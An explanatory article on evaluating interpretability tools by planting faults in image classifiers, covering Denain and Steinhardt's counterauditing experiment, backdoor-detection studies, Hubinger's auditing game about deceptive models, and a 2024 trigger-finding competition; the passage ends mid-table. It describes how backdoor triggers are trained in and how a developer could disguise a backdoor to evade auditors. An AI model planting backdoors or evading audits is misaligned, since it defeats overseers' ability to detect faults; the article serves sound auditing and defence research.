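# Auditing Visualizations: judging interpretability tools by whether they detect anomalous models

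## How interpretability tools work and how planted faults can test them

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained machine-learning model gets from its input to its output. Its tools give information that the output alone does not contain, such as a heat map marking the pixels in a photograph that did most to produce the label "cat". Engineers use these tools to look for faults in models. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Berkeley researchers Denain and Steinhardt (2022) proposed a way to test whether the tools would reveal a fault if a model had one. They assembled image models deliberately trained to be abnormal and checked whether five widely used tools gave visibly different results for these models than for normal ones.

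### Same accuracy, different behaviour

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and outputs a score for each class in a fixed list. Developers usually judge it by its accuracy on pictures held back from training. Those pictures tend to come from the same source as the training pictures, so a network can score well by exploiting a pattern that holds only in that source.

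In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. The network did well on further pictures from the search engine, but its accuracy at test time was only 82%. Heat maps showed that it relied on face and hairstyle. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, so gender was a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being part of what the label means. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, the retrained network reached 90% on a more balanced test set.

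Two networks can behave differently even when they share architecture, data and training settings. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues measured this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), and Denain and Steinhardt quote their figures for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. When only the random seed changes, which fixes such things as the starting weights, the standard deviation in accuracy is 0.001 on the ordinary test but up to 0.024 on stress tests with corrupted pictures.

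An attacker can also plant a fault on purpose. One such fault is a backdoor, an association between a trigger in the input and a wrong output. Suppose the attacker pastes a small yellow square into some of the training pictures and relabels those pictures "goldfish". The trained network classifies ordinary photographs correctly but classifies a truck with a yellow square on it as a goldfish. A test set without yellow squares will not reveal this. But the network's weights must encode the association, and it may leave traces in the activations (the numbers that each layer computes) even before anyone thinks to try a yellow square, so people hope to find such faults by examining the network's internals.

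### The five tools

Four of the tools in the 2022 experiment are feature attributions, also called saliency maps, which show how much each part of a picture contributed to the score of a class. All four start from the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if a pixel, or a value inside the network, changed slightly.

*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation. Software computes a gradient by working backwards from the score through the layers. Guided backpropagation does the same but sets negative values to zero at every rectifier (a unit that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero), keeping only contributions in favour of the class. The result is a crisp, detailed picture that resembles a line drawing of the photograph. However, if the photograph contains a cat and a dog, the pictures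 for "cat" and "dog" are nearly identical.

Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, repairs a weakness of the plain gradient. Where the score has levelled off, nudging a pixel no longer moves it, and the gradient is zero even for pixels that decided the outcome. The method therefore compares the picture $x$ with a neutral baseline $x'$, usually an all-black image, and gives pixel $i$ the attribution

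$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha ,$$

where $F$ is the network's score for the class. In words: fade the picture in from black, measure at each moment of the fade how strongly the score responds to pixel $i$, average those responses, and multiply by the distance the pixel itself has travelled from black. The attributions of all the pixels add up to the difference between the score for the picture and the score for the black image.

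For example, suppose the score rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. The gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, which misses this rise. The average slope from 0 to 2 is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the full rise of 1. For a photograph, the result typically looks like a scatter of bright points, densest on the parts that raised the score. A pixel that is black in the photograph gets zero whatever the network does, because it was already black in the starting image.

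Grad-CAM, the method behind the doctor and nurse maps, is coarser. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of small grids, each showing where a pattern occurs in the picture. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero. The viewer sees a blurry patch of colour over the picture. If the picture contains a cat and a dog, the patch covers the cat for the class "cat" and the dog for the class "dog".

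Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM patch by the guided backpropagation drawing, pixel by pixel. The result shows fine detail inside the patch and little outside it. In an image of a cat and a dog, for example, a patch over the cat keeps the cat's stripes, ears and eyes and removes the dog.

The fifth tool, the caricature, is a feature visualization, an image synthesized to show what some part of a network responds to. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe the general recipe: start from random noise and keep adjusting the image in whatever direction raises the activity of the chosen neuron or layer. Left unconstrained, this ends in high-frequency noise that excites the network and means nothing to a person, so practitioners add constraints, for example by jittering and rotating the image between steps. A caricature applies the recipe to one photograph.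 If $f_\ell(x)$ is the list of activations that photograph $x$ produces at layer $\ell$, the caricature is

$$\operatorname{argmax}_{x'} \; \langle f_\ell(x'), f_\ell(x) \rangle ,$$

the image $x'$ whose activations have the largest inner product with those of $x$. The inner product grows when the two lists point the same way, and it grows further when the activations of $x'$ get bigger. The viewer therefore sees a synthetic picture that exaggerates whatever the layer responded to in the photograph.

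### Why a convincing picture proves little

Good looks are a poor guide to any of this. Selvaraju and colleagues took photographs containing two kinds of object, showed 43 online workers a map made for one of the two, and asked which one it was. The workers answered correctly 44% of the time with guided backpropagation and 53% with an older method called deconvolution, although the researchers found the guided backpropagation maps more pleasing to the eye. (Guided Grad-CAM reached 61%.)

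A harder problem is that nobody knows the correct explanation of a real model's output. Suppose the map for a butterfly highlights the leaf it is sitting on. The method may have erred, or the network may really use leaves to recognize butterflies. Another common check is to alter the highlighted pixels and see whether the score falls, but it may fall only because the altered picture is unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues faced this problem and reported that they could think of no empirical test that separated a misbehaving model from a misbehaving method. They relied instead on axioms, which are formal properties that every attribution should have. Axioms rule out some methods, but they do not show whether the remaining maps would help an engineer find a fault.

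In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argued for judging explanations by whether they help with the task at hand. They wrote that much of the field relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". In their view, people need explanations when they cannot fully write down what they want from a system. For example, nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. The most direct evidence that an explanation helps comes from real users on a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with and without it. An easier experiment gives lay people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from the explanation. The easiest test involves no people and computes a proxy, such as how few features a model uses, but the proxy is useful only if earlier experiments with people have validated it. Barez (2026),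 in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, still finds that interpretability methods "rarely connect understanding to action".

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps without needing to know the correct explanation. They reasoned that if a map explains a network, damaging the network should change the map. In one test, they replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the maps before and after. In another, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If an explanation stays the same after the diagnoses are randomized, it cannot have explained how the scans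 relate to the diagnoses.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed however much of the network the researchers randomized. Integrated gradients gave mixed results. The pattern of positive and negative attributions was disrupted almost immediately, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The formula multiplies by the input, which helps explain the outline because it copies the structure of the photograph into the map. An edge detector, a simple program that traces contours without a trained network, produced images strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps.

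Researchers still run the check on new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). But it is a minimal test, because a network with random weights is about as broken as a network can be, whereas one with a backdoor may behave differently from a healthy network only when the trigger appears.

### Planting a fault

A tester who lacks a right answer can create one by planting a fault in a model. In the yellow square example, the tester trains the goldfish network, confirms that adding the square to new photographs changes the label to "goldfish", and then applies the tool. On a picture with the square, an attribution map should mark the square. More generally, the tool's results for this network should differ from its results for a network whose training pictures had no squares. If they don't, the tool has missed a known fault. Denain and Steinhardt call this counterauditing,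 since inspecting a model with a tool is an audit and planting faulty models tests whether the audit finds them.

*Auditing Visualizations* acknowledges that it is modeled on *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, in which Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted several kinds of fault and examined a range of attribution methods. To create a spurious cue, they pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting network sorted empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97% accuracy, which showed that it had learned the backgrounds. The researchers scored each attribution map by its structural similarity (1 for identical images, near 0 for unrelated ones) to an ideal map of the background. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a lenient version of the ideal map. Against a stricter version, which spreads all the relevance over the background,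 13 scored between 0.44 and 0.70 and two scored below 0.08.

Other faults went undetected. When the researchers flipped a tenth of the training labels, the map for a mislabelled picture looked much like the map for the same picture with its correct label, with similarities from 0.73 to 0.99. Guided backpropagation's maps again barely changed when the researchers randomized the upper layers.

The same study showed maps to 54 people, who acted as quality testers at a company selling a dog-breed classifier and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it. For the network with the spurious background, the median rating was 2 or 3, depending on the attribution method, and some participants still recommended it. Participants rejected the other faulty networks more firmly, but they relied mainly on seeing that the predicted breeds were wrong and little on the maps. Adebayo and colleagues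 acknowledge that the task may explain this, since people who know dogs can check the labels themselves.

In all of these tests, the researchers knew which fault to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines the case where the user does not. Its example is an engineer who receives a network that detects knee arthritis from a hospital tag on the X-ray, without knowing that it relies on the tag. The researchers planted three cues (a tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background) in networks for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds. They classed a network as spurious if adding the cue switched more than 85% of eligible pictures to the associated class, and as normal if the share was under 10% for every cue and class.

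With hand X-rays and a visible tag, the four attribution methods did well as long as someone supplied tagged X-rays. Their maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map marking only the tag. But the maps still scored 0.46 to 0.61 when the tagged X-rays went into normal networks that did not use the tag. An engineer relying on the maps could therefore have judged a normal network faulty. All four methods did poorly on the blurred background.

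For the engineer who has only untagged X-rays, the study compared the maps of spurious networks with those of normal ones. Guided backpropagation gave a similarity of 0.75, so its maps would hardly have raised suspicion. The other three methods gave 0.35 to 0.39. The researchers also took these results as a failure to expose the cue, which is debatable because such scores mean weak similarity by their own rule of thumb. The scores are hard to interpret without knowing how much the maps of two normal networks differ from each other. Denain and Steinhardt's design provides this baseline by measuring each suspect model against a set of normal models. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) revisited the unknown-cue setting with a different measure and concluded, more mildly, that some explanations may be effective there.

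The 2022 study's experiment with 200 people is less open to that objection. Participants rated dog-breed networks on the same five-point scale, and only some were told that spurious cues might be present. Among those who were not told, the median rating for a spurious network was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the network. Among those who were told, only the group using TCAV gave a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names in advance.

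### The auditing game

A similar idea had appeared in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend. *Automating Auditing* (Hubinger, 2021), a proposal for the new research organization Redwood Research, starts from a game that OpenAI's Clarity team had been using to measure its progress. One researcher alters a network, for example so that it labels pictures containing both a cat and a dog as "rifle". A colleague then tries to work out what was changed using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors.

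Hubinger's version uses language models and has three players. A judge writes down how the model should behave, for example that it should complete text as an average person on the internet would. An attacker secretly modifies a model to break that rule. An auditor, who can inspect the model's internals but not its training data or the original model, must describe what is wrong, and the judge scores the description. In one example, the attacker trains the model on false facts about capital cities, and the auditor gets a high score for finding them in the model's stored knowledge. In another, the attacker trains the model on news from one political side, and the auditor gets a medium-low score because it notices only that the model brings up politics too often.

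Hubinger would also let the auditor run the model on inputs, so that interpretability tools are judged against plain testing. The proposal responds to the worry that a deceptive model could behave well in every situation its developers can check. Hubinger thinks most interpretability work aims to understand some things about a model very well, while safety requires catching whatever is wrong with it. The second step of the plan is to train a language model to do the auditor's job.

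Hubinger acknowledges that every real model breaks a broad rule in countless ways, so an auditor can truthfully report a flaw that no attacker put there. Denain and Steinhardt, who do not cite the proposal, avoid this problem by defining abnormal behaviour as a departure from a set of normally trained models. They also require less of a tool than Hubinger requires of an auditor. The tool has to give unusual results for the faulty model, or for the inputs on which that model goes wrong, but nobody has to describe the fault.

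## The 2022 experiment on 24 anomalous image models

Denain and Steinhardt used 12 normally trained networks as reference models. All 12 are ResNet-50s, which are standard 50-layer image classifiers, and their training on ImageNet differed only in the random seed.

The 24 anomalous models fall into seven families.

| Family | Models | What is unusual about the training | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 3 | Random noise covers the training pictures | Stark |
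| Adversarial training | 6 | Small changes to the training pictures try to fool the network | Stark |
| Shape bias | 1 | Training pushes the network to rely on shape rather than texture | Stark |
| Spurious cue | 4 | An added cue predicts the label | Subtle |
| Backdoor | 6 | Pictures with a trigger carry a wrong label | Subtle |
| Missing class | 3 | One of the 1,000 classes is absent | Subtle |
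| Blurred faces | 1 | Faces in the photographs are blurred | Subtle |

Ten of the models have stark anomalies, which lower accuracy on ordinary test pictures, so an engineer could notice them without an interpretability tool. Such a tool would be most useful for the other 14, whose subtle anomalies show only on particular inputs. For example, a network trained without one of the 1,000 classes loses at most 0.001 in accuracy, which is no more than the standard deviation between random seeds that D'Amour and colleagues measured.

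### The anomaly score

Given one photograph and one network, each tool produces one picture. Write $v_M(x)$ for the picture that the tool produces from photograph $x$ and network $M$, $R_1, \dots, R_{12}$ for the reference models, and $d$ for the distance between two pictures. The anomaly score of $M$ on $x$ is

$$
s(M, x) = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{i}\; d\big(v_M(x),\, v_{R_i}(x)\big)}{\operatorname{mean}_{i<j}\; d\big(v_{R_i}(x),\, v_{R_j}(x)\big)} .
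$$

The numerator is the average distance from the suspect network's picture to the reference pictures, and the denominator is the average distance among the reference pictures. A score near 1 means the suspect network differs from the normal networks about as much as they differ from each other.

In an example with invented numbers and only three reference models, the distances among the reference heat maps are 0.18, 0.20 and 0.22, which average 0.20. The suspect's map lies 0.27, 0.30 and 0.33 away from them, which averages 0.30, so the score is 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5. With a second tool, the reference maps lie 0.40 apart on average, and the suspect's map lies an average of 0.44 away from them. The suspect's distance is larger than with the first tool, but the score is only 1.1 because the second tool's maps vary a lot even between normal networks.

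The experiment uses LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) for $d$. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced this distance to match human judgment, which pixel-by-pixel comparison does not match well. Blurring a photograph, for instance, changes its look a great deal but its pixel values only a little. LPIPS feeds both images to a trained image network and measures how far apart the resulting activations are. Zhang and colleagues calibrated it by asking online workers which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original, collecting 484,000 answers, and rescaling the activations to fit them.

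The experiment uses LPIPS in place of a person comparing the visualizations side by side, which makes it a proxy in Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms. The proxy is imperfect because the workers judged patches of photographs 64 pixels wide, not heat maps or caricatures. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) also reports that changes too small for people to see can often reverse such metrics' similarity rankings. An adversary has to search for those changes, so they are no reason to think that LPIPS misjudges ordinary heat maps. Still, an engineer might see nothing odd in visualizations with a high anomaly score, or notice something odd in ones with a low score.

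### Detecting anomalous models

For the detection test, Denain and Steinhardt sampled 50 photographs from ImageNet and averaged each model's scores over them. A tool detects a model if the model's average is higher than that of every reference model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the reference averages run from 0.96 to 1.05. A suspect model averaging 1.04 would not be detected, while averages of 1.06 and 3 would count equally as detections because the size of the margin doesn't matter.

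If a thirteenth normal model's score were exchangeable with the other 12, meaning that each of the 13 was equally likely to be the highest, the rule would flag it 1 time in 13, or about 8% of the time. At that false alarm rate, chance alone would produce about one detection among 14 models.

The tools detected nearly all of the ten stark models. Of the 14 subtle ones, caricatures detected seven, guided backpropagation six, integrated gradients five, and Grad-CAM and guided Grad-CAM four each. No tool detected any of the missing-class models or the model trained on blurred faces. The other ten subtle models had a spurious cue or a backdoor. All five tools did better than chance, but the largest gap between them, three models out of 14, is too small to rank them with any confidence.

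Surprisingly, guided backpropagation detected more of the subtle models than Grad-CAM, although it had failed the randomization check by Adebayo and colleagues and Grad-CAM had passed. The two findings are compatible because the anomaly score divides by the variation among reference models. If a tool's maps hardly vary between normal networks, even a faint difference in the suspect model's map can produce a high anomaly score.

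These miss rates matter when an auditor uses such a tool to declare a network healthy. Suppose that half of the networks an auditor receives have a subtle fault of the kinds tested here. Grad-CAM misses 10 out of 14 such networks and, by the calculation above, passes 12 out of 13 normal ones. When Grad-CAM shows nothing unusual, the probability of a fault falls only from 50% to 44%. With caricatures, it falls to 35%. An auditor who had never planted a fault would not know either miss rate, and the purpose of a counteraudit is to measure them.

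### Finding the inputs that cause trouble

The localization test checks whether a tool can help an engineer find out when an anomalous network goes wrong. Denain and Steinhardt took 40 normal and 40 abnormal images for each subtle model. For a backdoored network, the abnormal images contain the trigger. If a tool responds to the fault, the anomalous model's visualizations should differ more from the reference ones on the abnormal images, and those images should get higher anomaly scores.

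The measure of success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal image scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. With 40 images of each kind, there are 1,600 pairs to compare. An AUROC of 1 means that the abnormal image scores higher in every pair, and 0.6 means that it scores higher in 960 of them. Random scoring would give about 0.5.

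In the revised paper, 54% of the AUROCs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, which is close to chance. With samples of this size, a tool that did not respond to the fault at all would score in that range nearly 90% of the time, so the tools must be detecting something in a fair number of cases. Caricatures influence the 54% figure most because they account for 98 of the 154 AUROCs, as Denain and Steinhardt computed them at seven layers of each network. The four attribution methods account for the other 56.

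### The correction between the two versions

Denain and Steinhardt posted the paper on 27 June 2022 and a revision on 29 May 2023, and the two versions report different results for backdoors. In the first, the attribution methods performed around chance at localizing backdoors, which means picking out the images with a trigger, with AUROCs from 0.40 to 0.70. In the revision, the same table shows almost perfect AUROCs, from 0.94 to 1.00.

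The abstract changed accordingly. In 2022 the methods "generally fail" to distinguish the inputs that cause anomalous behaviour, and in 2023 they "often fail". The example of such inputs also changed, from images containing a backdoor trigger to images containing a spurious cue. The revised text contains no explanation of the new numbers.

The data that Denain and Steinhardt released doesn't either. It exists in two versions, each with separate files for the weights of all 36 networks, the images, and the results. The 3.4-gigabyte file, which by its size must hold the weights, has the same checksum in both versions, so the networks seem to have stayed the same. The other two files became slightly smaller, so the images and results seem to have changed. The release notes give no reason, and both versions are dated 24 June 2022, so it is unclear whether the second one belongs to the revised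 paper.

The 2022 version supports the claim that attribution maps cannot distinguish triggered images from clean ones, but the corrected 2023 version contradicts it. The correction also affects the 54% figure. Six backdoored models and four attribution methods give 24 AUROCs, all now 0.94 or higher. At most 32 of the remaining attribution results can be near chance, so at least 51 of the 83 near-chance localization results must come from caricatures, the best method for detecting subtle anomalies.

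The revised results also show that attribution maps can pick out the images containing a backdoor trigger in a set of images, but the same methods miss many of the subtly anomalous models when given only ordinary photographs. An auditor who does not know the trigger has only ordinary photographs, unless someone has already used the trigger on the network.

### Whether the tests are easy

Denain and Steinhardt base their argument on the tools' failures. They regard their tests as easy, so a tool that fails them is unlikely to work in a real audit, while passing is only weak evidence that it would. This is reasonable, because the comparison uses 12 healthy networks with the same architecture as the suspect network, which few auditors would have. Half of the images in the localization test are also abnormal, whereas in practice the inputs that trigger a fault may be extremely rare.

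In one respect, however, the detection test is hard, as a calculation that is not in the paper shows. Consider a network trained without one of the 1,000 classes. If the 50 photographs are a random draw from all classes, the probability that none of them belongs to the missing class is

$$
0.999^{50} \approx 0.95 .
$$

So in about 19 cases out of 20, the tool is given no image from the class the network has not learned. Even when one is included, the averaging hides it. If it scored 2 and the other 49 scored 1, the average would be 1.02. An auditor would need about 3,000 random photographs to have a 95% chance of including at least one from the missing class. The network may also treat similar classes a little differently, for example if the missing class is one dog breed among many, but this effect is indirect and could be small.

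The choice of photographs, as much as any weakness of the tools, may therefore explain why no tool detected a missing-class model. A simpler and more effective check for such a model is to run it on a labelled test set and count how often it predicts each class, which will reveal one class that it never predicts.

A defender of the test can reply that a real auditor does not have the affected inputs either. If a tool reveals the fault only on affected inputs, the auditor could often learn as much by running the network on those inputs and reading the labels. Detection without affected inputs is also sometimes possible. Caricatures of ordinary ImageNet photographs, which do not contain the planted triggers, still detected seven of the ten models with backdoors or spurious cues.

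Both points are right. The detection test gives a fair idea of what an auditor would achieve with these tools and 50 random photographs, but a poor idea of whether the tools would respond to a missing class if shown an example of it. The localization test is better evidence on that question because it supplies 40 affected images per model, and many of its results are still near chance. Since the revision, however, its results no longer support the conclusion that attribution methods generally perform poorly, because they do very well on backdoors.

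### Where the normal models come from

Another limit of the design is that someone has to supply the reference models. A university group can afford to train a dozen extra ResNet-50s, but for the largest models even one extra training run may be too expensive.

What counts as normal also depends on the reference models. If twelve reference networks were trained on the doctor and nurse pictures from Selvaraju and colleagues, they would probably all rely on gender, and a thirteenth trained the same way would look normal. A model can also be anomalous without being faulty. The 2022 experiment counts adversarially trained networks as anomalous, even though developers use adversarial training deliberately to make networks harder to fool.

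Denain and Steinhardt suggest that later work could look for "deviation from a specification", comparing a model with a description of how it should behave instead of with normal reference models. This would catch faults that all the normal models share, and nobody would need to train those models. But every real model violates a broad specification somewhere, which is also a difficulty in Hubinger's auditing game, and a complete specification may be impossible to write.

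Reference models are practical in some settings. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025), which does not cite the 2022 experiment, describes a hypothetical consumer protection authority that poses as a customer of a company that trains networks. The authority chooses the data and the training recipe, so it can train the same network itself for comparison. It wants to know whether the company has planted a semantic backdoor, which responds to a whole category of natural images instead of a small pattern. In one example, a network that sorts pictures into ten classes has been secretly trained to label fruit and vegetables as "horse".

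The authority trains 14 clean networks, which differ only in random seed, and 14 with backdoors that it chooses. It measures how far each network lies from the clean ones and sets the threshold that best separates the two groups. The backdoored networks are an addition to Denain and Steinhardt's design, which sets its threshold from normal models alone. To test the method, Berta and colleagues classified each of the 28 networks using the other 27. With ordinary training, they classified 26 correctly on each of two collections of photographs. When the authority asked for adversarial training instead, they classified all 28 correctly on one collection, and all 28 on the other at the milder of two strengths.

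These results were obtained without any visualization. The distance compares only the scores that two networks assign to each class, here on ordinary test pictures. The results can't be compared directly with the 2022 experiment, because these networks had ten classes instead of 1,000 and each backdoor covered a whole category of images. But the study shows that an auditor with reference models can sometimes find a backdoor from outputs alone, and a visualization method would have to improve on that to be worth using. The 2022 detection counts do not include a baseline that uses only outputs.

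A company that knows the method can try to evade it by training the backdoored network to imitate a clean network's scores on ordinary pictures. Berta and colleagues tested this with a mixture of disguised and undisguised backdoors and a pool of 180 networks. They measured success by adding the share of backdoored networks caught to the share of clean networks cleared and subtracting 1, so that guessing gives 0 and perfect detection gives 1. The result was 0.48 with ordinary test pictures and 0.72 with pictures generated from the suspect network itself. To generate these, they searched for images that the network confidently assigned to a class even though its internal features for them were unlike those for real examples of the class. For the horse network, some of these images resembled fruit. Generating pictures is one way to address the problem of the 50 random photographs, because the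 auditor constructs likely triggers instead of relying on one to appear by chance.

Enlarging the pool beyond a very small size helped little, which suggests that about a dozen reference models can be enough. Berta and colleagues still estimate that the method costs about a hundred times as much as training a single network, though the authority can reuse its pool as long as the test stays secret. The method would also flag a company that had only cut training short to save money. It cannot check a network trained on a company's private data, because the authority cannot train a normal one for comparison.

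## Tests of whether people can find backdoors planted in image models

An auditor who learns that a network is abnormal still has to find out what is wrong with it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether interpretability tools help with this. They point out that the 2022 experiment requires training multiple models, whereas their test needs only one network with known backdoors. In the main part of the test, a tool succeeds if it helps a person identify the trigger.

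### Twelve backdoors in one network

The researchers planted 12 backdoors of three types in one ResNet-50 by training it further on ImageNet pictures, a small share of which they had altered. For a patch backdoor, they pasted a small picture, such as a smiley emoji, at a random place in a photograph and changed the label to "bullfrog". For a style backdoor, they redrew the whole photograph in a texture such as jellybeans. For a natural-feature backdoor, they changed only the labels. For example, they used an object detector to search the training photographs for forks, and relabelled about one photograph in 1,500 as "cicada".

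| Type | Backdoors | Example | Pictures with the trigger that get the planted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 4 | Smiley emoji → bullfrog | 92–98% |
| Style | 4 | Elephant skin → ice cream | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | 4 | Fork → cicada | 31–43% |

Half of the patch and style backdoors are meant to work only on images of a single class. For example, a green star makes the network label a wallet as an orangutan, but the network was trained not to react to the star on other objects.

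Casper and colleagues think the natural-feature backdoors may be the most realistic, because any ImageNet network learns to associate forks with food in much the same way. These backdoors are also the weakest. Casper told the podcast host Daniel Filan in an interview that the network learned these associations less firmly because the object detector was imperfect and natural objects vary in shape, angle and position.

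### Attribution maps against an edge detector

Casper and colleagues tested the attribution methods on pictures that already contained the trigger, which gave the imagined user a large advantage. They pasted patches into 100 photographs and ran 16 attribution methods on two backdoored networks, a ResNet-50 and an older design, VGG-19. They scored each attribution map by its pixel-by-pixel correlation with an ideal map, which is 1 on the patch and 0 everywhere else. As a baseline, they scored an edge detector, which Adebayo and colleagues had compared with saliency maps in 2018.

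Only one method, occlusion, consistently beat the edge detector. Occlusion covers one part of the picture after another and records how far the class score falls each time. Five other methods did modestly better than the edge detector on average. Integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, which Denain and Steinhardt had also tested, were not among these six.

Accounts of this result differ in tone. Casper and colleagues write that attribution methods "often struggle to highlight" the triggers, and they report few signs of success. In their 2023 revision, Denain and Steinhardt write that most of the methods could approximately locate the trigger but failed to beat a simple baseline. Both accounts can be true, since a map may roughly match the patch and still do no better than the edge detector. Casper and colleagues add on their project website that the result does not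 necessarily make the methods useless.

Suppose a map has a correlation of 0.3 with a pasted smiley. If the baseline edge detector also gets 0.3, because a smiley has strong outlines, the score is no evidence that the map reflects anything about the network.

The 2022 design has a different safeguard. An edge detector could never distinguish an abnormal network from the reference models, because it draws the same picture for every network. The near-perfect localization scores for backdoors in the revised 2022 results are compatible with the weak maps here, since a map can change when a trigger appears and still not mark the right pixels.

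A more demanding baseline is to look at the pictures without any tool, which Casper told Filan would probably be simpler and better. Even occlusion adds little here by that standard, because anyone can see a smiley pasted onto a photograph. Casper accepts that attribution may have other uses, such as showing whether a hiring system based a decision on an applicant's race.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) introduced another test of attribution maps, BackX, in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. They take a picture with a trigger, replace the pixels the map ranks highest with the corresponding pixels from the clean original, and check whether the network still gives the planted label. With a good map, replacing only a few pixels removes the trigger. Because the new pixels come from the original picture, the test largely avoids the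 problem that altered pictures may look unlike anything in the training data.

Of the nine methods in BackX, those that use pixel-level gradients, including integrated gradients, generally did better than Grad-CAM and a related method. The results also depended on settings that are easy to overlook, such as whether a map keeps its negative values or makes them positive. More visible triggers were no easier to locate. Yang and colleagues left out occlusion and similar methods, which they consider unreliable and computationally demanding, so BackX provides no evidence for or against occlusion's success in the 2023 test. Its ranking of the nine methods also doesn't show whether any of them would beat an edge detector.

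### Synthesizing the trigger

An engineer who does not suspect forks has no reason to collect pictures of them, but feature synthesis methods don't require such pictures. They construct images that push the network towards a chosen answer, here "cicada", and something like a fork may appear in those images.

Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods and two new ones. Four are versions of feature visualization. The other five search for a patch that, when pasted into a photograph, makes the network give the chosen answer. Some adjust the patch's pixels directly. Others, called robust feature-level adversaries, adjust an image generator (a network trained to produce realistic pictures), which makes the patches look more like real objects. One of the new methods, SNAFUE, generates patches this way and then searches a large collection of real pictures for those that the network processes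 most like the generated patches.

The researchers recruited 1,000 people and divided them into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the images from one method, and the tenth saw the images from all nine. For each backdoor, participants chose which of eight options the images resembled. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. Participants using the best method were correct 49% of the time, according to *Challenges and Prizes*, MIT CSAIL's web page for a follow-up competition. Combining all nine methods gave the best results overall, though not by a statistically significant margin.

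Some of the correct answers must have been lucky guesses. If a share $r$ of the answers came from recognizing the trigger and the rest were random, then

$$
r + \frac{1 - r}{8} = 0.49 , \qquad r \approx 0.42 .
$$

Results also differed greatly between types of backdoor, and no method succeeded on the style backdoors. If people answered the four style questions at chance, an average of 49% over all 12 questions implies about 67% on the other eight.

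How well feature visualization worked depended on how the software represented the image. It showed no convincing sign of success when the image was stored as a sum of waves. When a small network computed each pixel's colour from its position, visualizations of the class score were among the best images in the study. Visualizations of individual neurons were less helpful. Casper and colleagues suggest that a trigger usually activates a pattern across many neurons, and that single neurons also respond to distracting features. Because the choice of image representation mattered so much, a poor result may reflect a tool's settings. The caricatures in the 2022 experiment used one software library's default settings, and other settings might have changed their scores.

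The result also depends on who looks at the images. For the fork, one method produced what Casper described to Filan as something like a pile of spaghetti in front of grey stripes that resembled tines. Participants answered "bowl". Casper, who knows that stripes tend to excite image networks, would probably have answered "fork". The survey did not explain how the methods worked, and Casper regards its results as a probable floor on what informed users could achieve. (An automated judge, the image-and-text model CLIP, did worse than the participants.)

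In other respects the survey was easier than a real audit. Participants chose from a list of eight options that included the answer, which an auditor would not have. The researchers also generated images only for classes that had a backdoor, while an auditor would have to examine all 1,000 classes. Because no question covered a class without a backdoor, the survey did not measure how often people would see a trigger where none exists.

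### The 2024 competition

Filan doubted that synthesis methods should find backdoors at all. Suppose a network labels pictures of dogs, and a few pictures of Filan's face, as "dog". A search for images that produce this label should normally find dogs, because they are its usual cause.

Some contestants found a way around this problem in a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. One task was to beat the 49% record on the original 12 backdoors, again with 100 people answering the questions. Yun's team set a new record with a modified version of the image-generator method, but the style backdoors were still hard to find.

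In the other task, contestants had to identify the triggers of four secret natural-feature backdoors that the organizers had planted in the same network. They could use any method but had only one guess per trigger. The task received five entries.

| Planted label | Secret trigger | Pictures with the trigger that get the planted label | Entries that named it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn mower | Spoon | 24% | 5 |
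| Drum | Carrot | 32% | 3 |
| Coho salmon | Chair | 18% | 4 |
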